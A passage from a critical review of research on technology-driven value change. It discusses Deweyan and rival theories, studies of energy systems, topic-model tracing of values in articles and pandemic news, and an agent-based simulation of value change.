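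Dynamism fits poorly among the types of value change. If values are generalized values, and dynamism leaves these unchanged, then no value has changed by the paper's own definition. Dynamism is better understood as the local reinterpretation from which adaptation may later develop.

The three dynamics also do not cover the loss of a value. Hopster's example is chastity, which matters much less in Western morality than it did before the sexual revolution. A pragmatist can easily say that people stop using a value, like any other tool, when they no longer need it. But the causal chain begins with a technology that creates a problem, and if the pill made chastity less necessary, it did so by removing one.

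### Rival explanations

Swierstra, who called the pill a motor of moral change, also draws on pragmatism. He distinguishes "cold" morality, the routines people take for granted, from "hot" ethics, the debate that begins when something such as a new technology disrupts those routines. Van de Poel and Kudina consider their account compatible with his but more precise, because it divides the disruption into an indeterminate situation, a reaction to it, and a conflict between that reaction and a generalized value.

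Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel are more critical of Swierstra in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (2022). They imagine a world in which the pill arrives and people get used to new sexual norms as they would to living in a city, so that their routines change without disruption. Conversely, a chip for selecting children's characteristics might be deeply disturbing before anyone had used it, and so before any routine had changed.

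The bioethicist Robert Baker compares moral revolutions to scientific ones. In his view, moral revolutions can occur when people accumulate moral anomalies, things that do not fit the established paradigm. Van de Poel and Kudina interpret an anomaly as a conflict between immediate and generalized values that local inquiry has failed to resolve. Baker also stresses the role of dissidents, such as the women who demanded public latrines in nineteenth-century Britain. Nickel and colleagues object that this emphasis downplays the invention of the flushing toilet.

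In *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, Nickel (2020) focuses on cases where a technology undermines a norm and no new one clearly replaces it. People may then not know their own obligations or what they can expect of others. He explores the idea that this uncertainty is itself a harm, but considers exceptions, such as when it leads to better norms.

His main historical case is the mechanical ventilator, which could keep a patient's heart and lungs working after the brain had stopped. Nickel and colleagues cite the neurologist C. Miller Fisher, who described such patients in 1955 and recalled that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anaesthesiologists turned to Pope Pius XII, who left it to doctors to define death. Two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from the Pope's statement. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed criteria for what became known as brain death,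 and most doctors soon accepted them, though critics complained that the committee was too concerned with making organs available for transplants. This is a good example of inquiry in Dewey's sense, since people began with a problem they could hardly describe and ended with a new concept. But van de Poel and Kudina think values can also change without uncertainty, when the conflict appears as a controversy in which both sides can be quite sure of themselves.

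Nickel's later pluralistic model starts from differences between individuals. He imagines a teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s who makes friends online and comes to value open access and a playful kind of community. Because the setting is new to him, he doesn't have to give up any existing values. Nickel calls this emergent value change, and he also counts the right to be forgotten as an example. This differs from van de Poel and Kudina's "value emergence", which depends on whether a society's new value adapts an earlier one. Nickel also gives the example of polarisation on social media, where people with moderately different values drift apart without at first noticing that their values have changed.

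These examples are a problem for an explanation that begins with unease, because nobody in them feels much unease until the groups come into conflict. Nickel and colleagues, who include van de Poel and Kudina, acknowledge that social media appear to cause moral disruption by circumventing inquiry. The Deweyan account therefore leaves out a route that may be very common, though this doesn't refute it, because van de Poel and Kudina claim to describe only "one of the main ways" in which technology changes values.

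Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, offer a broader list. They set aside whether technology changes what is actually right or good, and identify six ways in which it changes moral beliefs and practices:

- It changes people's options. Ventilators made it possible to preserve a patient's organs after brain death.
- It changes the costs of a decision. Contraception greatly reduced the risk of unwanted pregnancy.
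- It enables new relationships, with distant people and perhaps with robots.
- It changes what people expect of each other. Because of email and smartphones, many employers expect quick replies.
- It changes the balance of power. Citizens can film police brutality, and governments can monitor citizens.
- It changes how people perceive a situation. Ultrasound lets expecting parents see a fetus as a separate being or as a possible patient.

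Such effects can lead to others. Danaher and Sætra cite Adshade's argument that contraception weakened the taboo on sex outside marriage, which led some people to have children outside marriage and so eventually reduced the stigma of that too.

Most of this is compatible with the Deweyan account. The six mechanisms describe how a technology changes people's circumstances, and van de Poel and Kudina describe how people then arrive at a new value. A new option or a shift in power can easily create an indeterminate situation. Lower costs fit less well, because people may start doing something and come to approve of it without ever feeling that anything was wrong. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that a technology's moral effects depend on concepts such as brain death and reproductive autonomy. This is close to van de Poel and Kudina's idea that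 people need suitable tools to make sense of a new situation.

### Can inquiry start without values and judge itself?

If values help people notice what is morally at stake, people seem to need some values already to recognise an unsettling situation. This matters most for value emergence, which would then always be the adaptation of an older value. Van de Poel and Kudina reply that unease comes before values. People will try out their existing values once they start to inquire, but these may be irrelevant to the problem.

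The reply works for the imaginary society without justice, since people don't need a theory of distribution to be angry about going hungry. It is less convincing for the real cases. People who disliked Google Glass already had expectations about privacy, and anyone upset by the effects of pesticides presumably cared about wildlife or health beforehand. The reply shows that a value could emerge from unease alone, but it doesn't show that sustainability emerged that way.

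The story of the imaginary society also departs from the general causal chain. In that chain, a conflict between an immediate reaction and a generalized value is supposed to trigger inquiry, as it does for Jane. But the imaginary society has no relevant generalized value. Its conflict is between different people's reactions: some want to keep their food, and others resent that. This is a good reason to inquire, but the description of the chain should have included it.

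It is harder to explain how people can tell whether an inquiry has succeeded, because they judge this using values that the inquiry may be changing. Van de Poel and Kudina answer that people judge the situation and the values together, and justify their conclusions by how well these fit with earlier judgements and with those of others. Kudina (2023), in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, similarly presents morality as a practice of sense-making in which people, technologies and culture play a part. The external world also limits what people can conclude, since Jane's redefining justice would not change the fact that Bob is still hungry after lunch.

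This answer does not rule out bad solutions, however. Suppose people had gradually stopped minding that strangers might be filming them through Google Glass. Their unease would have gone, so by Dewey's standard the situation would be settled and the inquiry would seem to have succeeded. But they might only have become resigned to losing something valuable. Van de Poel and Kudina could reply that the loss would later cause new unease, which often happens but is not guaranteed. A realist would say that the loss is bad whether or not anyone feels it. Without a standard like that, it is hard to support Van de Poel and Kudina's hope that continued inquiry will "gradually improve the human condition".

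In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following*, Lane (2025) criticises the related work on moral uncertainty by Nickel and his co-authors. He argues that heated disagreement and personal discomfort cannot make a technology disruptive, because they are normal in healthy moral inquiry, just as competition between theories is normal in science. In his view, a socially disruptive technology undermines inquiry instead of triggering it, because people lose the "deep agreement" in judgement that allows them to argue productively.

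The point about discomfort does little to weaken the Deweyan account, in which unease is where inquiry starts. But van de Poel and Kudina assume that people have enough in common to inquire together. Many people who lack this common ground could feel uneasy about a technology and never arrive at a shared value. Polarisation on social media may be an example. Lane acknowledges that his alternative also has a disadvantage, since it gives little help in explaining how technologies cause disruption or in anticipating it. Designers who want to prepare for value change need to do both.

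## Studies of energy systems and a simulated society

The ValueChange team tested many of its ideas on energy systems because, as van de Poel and Taebi (2022) explain in *Value Change in Energy Systems*, these systems last for decades and are costly to change. They add that when the values built into these systems no longer match society's, the controversy can cause an energy project to fail.

Sustainability is one of several values at issue. Energy autarky, the self-sufficiency of a region or community, seems to have gained importance as power generation became less centralised. Van de Poel and Taebi also list energy justice and energy democracy as new values of the last decade, though justice and democracy are old values that became relevant to a technology, as truth did in the debate about social media.

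Van de Poel and Taebi suggest several drivers of value change. New moral problems can call for new values, much as in the explanation built on Dewey, and public controversy about a technology can shift values. Another driver is convergence, in which engineers merge two technologies and the values of both fields become relevant to the result. Convergence is a useful addition because it doesn't depend on unease. For example, an engineer who puts software into a power grid has to think about cybersecurity even if nobody is upset.

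### Replacement or reinterpretation?

*An Interpretation of Value Change* (Melnyk, 2021), a product of the same project, rejects the common description of the energy transition as a clash between an older generation that valued prosperity and a younger one that values sustainability. Melnyk associates this description with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values are many, distinct and often incompatible, so that people sometimes face tragic choices. She prefers the view of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that genuine values support one another and that if two values seem to conflict, somebody has probably misunderstood at least one of them.

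Melnyk's example is a birthday cake with exactly one slice per guest. If someone takes two slices, liberty seems to conflict with equality. Dworkin would answer that this apparent conflict relies on a crude idea of liberty as the freedom to do whatever one wants.

On climate change, Melnyk draws on Henry Shue's three principles of equity between rich and poor countries. Shue holds that those who gained an unfair advantage by imposing burdens on others owe them something in return, that those with the most resources should contribute the most to a common effort, and that nobody should fall below a decent minimum while others have more than enough. He argues that all three principles lead to the same conclusion about who should pay to protect the environment. On this reading, equity covers both the development of poor countries and the protection of the climate. Melnyk concludes that values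 such as justice have expanded to include the environment, and that the generations differ in how fast this has happened, not in their fundamental values.

Her case against Berlin is partly practical, since she thinks people who believe they face an insoluble dilemma will stop looking for a solution or attend only to the considerations that suit them. That is a good reason to look for a reinterpretation first, but it doesn't show that one always exists. Under the procedure she takes from Dworkin's approach, people should adopt a reinterpretation if it removes the conflict and fits their earlier commitments. The procedure doesn't cover cases where no reinterpretation does both. She also concedes that Dworkin relies on shared practices, which may not exist yet for a new technology and may themselves have to change in the case of the climate.

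A conflict between values can also shrink without anyone reinterpreting them. If wind power becomes cheaper than coal, for example, prosperity and sustainability will conflict less.

Research on digital energy platforms suggests that values also change in ways other than reinterpretation. As van de Poel and Taebi report, Niet, Dekker and van Est found that sustainability had gained priority on these platforms, that security had broadened to include cybersecurity, and that control over digital technology had become relevant. Only the change in security is clearly a reinterpretation. Niet and colleagues also found tensions over self-determination, a level playing field and public control, so the new interpretations had not resolved the conflicts.

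Correljé, Pesch and Cuppen focus more on how a change in values becomes established. *Understanding Value Change in the Energy Transition* (2022) draws on original institutional economics, a school that combines Dewey's philosophy with the study of habits and institutions. They argue that people first reframe concerns, such as those about safety or the environment, as values, which become part of their beliefs and habits. Collective action may then build the revised values into procedures, norms and incentives. Their account is compatible with Melnyk's view but adds this institutional step, which matters a lot for energy because a new understanding of justice won't alter a power grid until someone changes the rules for running it.

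Values can also become rigid. Joost Alleblas, another member of the team, studied the political debate about a tidal power project in the United Kingdom. He distinguishes values from ideals, which allow no compromise and which nobody can fully achieve. Ideals came to dominate the debate, and they stalled the project but also kept people from abandoning it. The ValueChange researchers usually worry that values will change while technology stays the same, but in this case the ideals stayed fixed while the power station was still being planned.

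### Tracing values in half a century of articles

Case studies like these cover one technology at a time. To cover more, de Wildt, van de Poel and Chappin (2021) used topic models in *Tracing Long-term Value Change in (Energy) Technologies*. These are statistical models that find groups of words that tend to occur together in a large body of text. A keyword search for "privacy" misses articles about encryption that don't use that word, but adding "private" brings in articles about private ownership. A topic model gives each topic a probability for every word in the vocabulary, so it takes account of the words around a term. One model assigned to the topic of privacy an article on combining smart electricity meter readings. Combining readings is a recognised way to protect privacy, but the article does not mention privacy in its title, keywords or abstract.

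Their worked example uses 21,731 articles on nuclear energy from the academic database Scopus. The software analysed each article's title, keywords and abstract, and a statistical measure of quality suggested a model with 275 topics. By default, such software finds the most prominent themes, which may not be values, so the researchers supply "anchor words" that steer a topic towards the value they want to trace.

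Choosing anchor words takes some trial and error. With "sustainability" as the only anchor, the topic also included words such as "economics" and "proliferation". Adding "renewable energy" helped, but it tied the topic to one way of being sustainable. The team found that the model had left out 293 articles that used words like "sustainable", including one about managing resources. They settled on the near-synonyms "sustainability", "sustainable", "renewable", "durability" and "durable". After that, no article outside the topic contained any of the first three words.

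That check is weaker than it sounds, because the three words were also anchors. It shows that the model no longer misses articles that name the value, but not how many it misses that discuss the value in other words. Finding those articles was the reason for using a topic model.

De Wildt and colleagues then tested one hypothesis for each of van de Poel's five kinds of value change, using several collections of articles.

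| Kind of change | Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability emerged in energy policy in the 1980s | It appeared in the 1970s and reached over 40% of articles by 2020 |
| A value becomes relevant | Efficiency and economic viability come first, moral and social values later | Largely confirmed; justice appeared only in the last decade and remained rare |
| Priorities shift | Such shifts affect how fast a technology spreads | In nuclear energy, safety overtook economic viability after the late 1980s, and fewer new reactors followed |
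| People understand a value differently | Privacy is increasingly about information | Privacy of communication grew, but the other seven types persisted |
| People specify a value differently | Nuclear safety acquires new specifications | Passive safety emerged in the late 1980s and joined the older specifications |

(Passive safety systems shut a reactor down by means of natural forces such as gravity, whereas active ones need an operator or an electrical system.)

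The result on sustainability is the most striking, since the word hardly appeared until the late 1980s. De Wildt and colleagues infer that the value existed before it had its present name, and that words like "renewable" may have expressed it at first. But after the 1973 oil crisis, people also had reason to write about renewable energy as a way to depend less on imported oil. Someone would have to read the early articles to know whether they were about sustainability or security of supply.

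The nuclear result is suggestive at best. De Wildt and colleagues note that their data can't show causes, and they cite evidence that orders for new reactors in the United States had stopped before safety became the main concern. The number of articles on safety might also have grown because engineers had found more ways to improve it, rather than because people valued it more.

The last two results fit Melnyk's gradual picture rather well. In neither case did a new understanding or specification drive out the old ones.

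All these texts are academic, so they most directly show what researchers wrote about. Using the method also requires some programming, and de Wildt and colleagues recommended turning it into a more accessible tool. ValueMonitor, which the team now recommends to designers, has the same function. TU Delft's *Research gaps in the energy transition* describes a plan to develop the method further and check how well one faculty's research reflects the values people express in society. For either purpose, it matters a great deal what topic frequency measures.

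### The pandemic in the news

*COVID-19 and Changing Values* (Van de Poel, de Wildt and van Kooten Pássaro, 2022) used the pandemic to study how values change within months, tracing eleven values in news articles. In 91,180 Reuters world-news articles from January 2016 to March 2020, the share that addressed health and safety rose from under 10% to over 50% in three months. The shares that addressed democracy, privacy and socio-economic equality fell well below their usual range.

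For the following months they used a different collection of only COVID-19 news from the United States, the United Kingdom, South Africa, India, Japan and South Korea. Health and safety started at 60% or more in every country, dropped to about 40% between April and June 2020, and then stabilised. Most other values became more frequent. The team concluded that the pandemic had caused a sudden shock and that its long-term effects on values might well be limited.

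One can't join the two collections into a single curve. Suppose that 20% of all news in February was about COVID-19 and that 60% of it addressed health. COVID-19 articles addressing health would then make up 12% of all news. If by May 70% of all news was about COVID-19 and 40% of it addressed health, they would make up 28%. Health would have become more than twice as prominent in the news overall, but less prominent in coverage of the pandemic. The team acknowledges that only a collection of all news could settle the matter, and theirs ended too early.

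A deeper problem with using word counts to identify values is that an article can contain words associated with a value without expressing that value. The anchor words for health and safety included "health" and "deaths", and "health minister" and "health officials" were among the topic's ten most probable terms. A report that a health minister had announced more deaths would fit this topic very well, whatever its writer or readers valued. The team checked by hand that the articles in each topic did address the value, but in a pandemic it is hard to distinguish reporting a fact about health from expressing a value.

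Low frequency can also mislead, because a value that people rarely mention may be secure. References to democracy and privacy rose most in South Africa and India. Van de Poel and colleagues speculate that laws and institutions may protect these values better in the other four countries, so that people there discuss them less. In the United States, the share of articles referring to socio-economic equality rose from about 10% to about 40% between June and August 2020, after the killing of George Floyd. Americans may have come to care more about equality, or journalists may have had more to report, and the frequency of references doesn't show which explanation is right.

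As a partial check, the team compared its results with a survey in 24 countries by Lampert and colleagues. Relative to the period before the pandemic, the two methods agreed on the direction of change for only 2 of 11 values. For changes during the pandemic, they agreed on 6. Van de Poel and colleagues suggest that the survey's first round, held between late January and mid-March 2020, came too late to capture people's values before the pandemic. That may be right, but the agreement on changes during the pandemic is still only about what chance would produce.

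The team also compared its results with Schwartz's theory of reinforcing and conflicting values and found agreement for seven of ten values in both periods. But one of those seven is health and safety, and the team used the movement of that value to derive its predictions for the others.

Another survey, described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, found that people gave safety higher priority as soon as the pandemic began, which agrees with the Reuters data. But by late 2020 the same people cared less about others and nature than before, whereas equality and sustainability had become more frequent in news about COVID-19.

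Van de Poel and colleagues reply that surveys measure personal values, while news articles mainly reflect social ones. The two can diverge, as Bicchieri's work on norms suggests. But if disagreement with surveys never counts against the method, it is hard to see what would. A fairer test would ask people what they think others in their country value, since van de Poel suggests that social values are beliefs of this kind. Until someone runs this test, the word counts are better evidence of what a society pays attention to than of what it values. They can still help designers decide what to investigate, because they show sudden rises in attention.

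### A society in a computer

Texts can show when people began to discuss a value but not why. De Wildt and van de Poel (2024), in *Modelling Value Change*, approached the second question with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple actors follow rules and produce a collective result. They wanted to know whether rules based on the Deweyan explanation would reproduce patterns that other scholars had described in real societies. The model works roughly as follows:

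1. An agent chooses a technology to meet one of the society's needs. It prefers technologies that the society's values make acceptable and that agents have often used before.
2. Using the technology may worsen a moral problem, whose severity ranges from 0 to 10. The more practice agents have with a technology, the less harm it does.
3. If the society has the relevant value, it can recognise the problem early. Otherwise it notices only when the severity passes a threshold.
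4. An agent can then respond in three ways. Value dynamism makes the relevant value more important for a while, value adaptation does so permanently, and innovation may yield a technology that fits the society's values.
5. A value fades if the problems it helps to recognise have not occurred for some time.

For example, a society that values safety and reliability may choose coal over nuclear power. Pollution builds up unnoticed until it becomes undeniable, and sustainability emerges as a value. Coal then looks worse and nuclear power better. The society may also invent wind turbines, but their noise creates a new problem.

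Six settings distinguish one society from another. Three give the probability of each response, and the others are openness to change, how long the society remembers unused values, and the size of sudden changes in its needs. These changes stand for external shocks, such as a drought that makes food more urgent. De Wildt and van de Poel ran the model 7,168 times with different combinations of settings.

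The model is somewhat narrower than the theory. In the original account, as de Wildt and van de Poel summarise it, dynamism and adaptation can change how people understand a value as well as how important it is. In the model, both change only a value's importance, and emergence is an adaptation that starts from zero importance.

**Stable values.** When societies forgot values quickly (a memory below 20 on a scale of 0 to 100), they mostly discovered problems only once they had become severe. With a longer memory, they discovered more problems through their values, and the total severity was lower. This supports the idea that societies need fairly stable values, but the model's rules already nearly imply the result, since values help agents notice problems early. De Wildt and van de Poel also added this pattern to their list only after they realised that values could disappear in the model,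 so it is a less independent test.

The total severity of moral problems over a run averaged about 600,000. The worst runs, above 850,000, mostly combined large shocks with an openness of 31 or less out of 100. More open societies had fewer perceived problems at any time, but they also had more unperceived ones and created more new ones, probably because they kept adopting new technologies. Openness therefore had only a small overall benefit. This result is more interesting because it would have been hard to predict from the model's rules.

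De Wildt and van de Poel define moral revolutions as large changes in the importance of values within a short time. The number of moral problems averaged 7,242 before a revolution, compared with 5,549 in general. This resembles Baker's account, in which anomalies accumulate before a revolution. Revolutions were also more common after stronger shocks and in societies with few values, often only two.

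In the model, lock-in means that a society keeps using a technology it considers morally unacceptable. De Wildt and van de Poel expected lock-in where values changed and innovation was low, but the simulations did not confirm this. Societies with little innovation and much dynamism had many short lock-ins, because their values kept returning to the old level while the technology stayed the same. Longer lock-ins occurred in highly innovative societies that relied on permanent adaptation and rarely on temporary change.

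The model cannot produce lock-in where a better technology is already available, because its agents always prefer an acceptable technology to an unacceptable one. Yet this kind of lock-in makes energy systems troublesome. Countries still burn gas and coal although wind turbines exist, largely because replacing a whole system is slow and expensive. A model with switching costs would be closer to the problem the project set out to solve.

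De Wildt and van de Poel acknowledge limits to what their simulations can establish. They did not compare the model with data from real societies, so reproducing a pattern does not show that the theory is empirically right. They also did not test rival theories, which might reproduce the same patterns. They found it hard to tell which results came from the Deweyan account and which from assumptions they had added to make the model run. The simulated agents all share the same values, so the model can't represent groups whose values diverge.

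In an editorial in *Modelling Values in Social, Technical, and Ecological Systems*, Melnyk, Edmonds and colleagues (2024), including van de Poel, point out that a theory is of little use in a simulation if it is wrong. They note that most modellers use psychological theories of value because these have much more evidence behind them than philosophical ones.

The model's code is public on CoMSES Net as *Modelling value change*, so other researchers could run the missing comparison. For instance, they could make the importance of values change at random rather than in response to moral problems. If any of the four patterns still appeared, that pattern would not be evidence for the Deweyan explanation.
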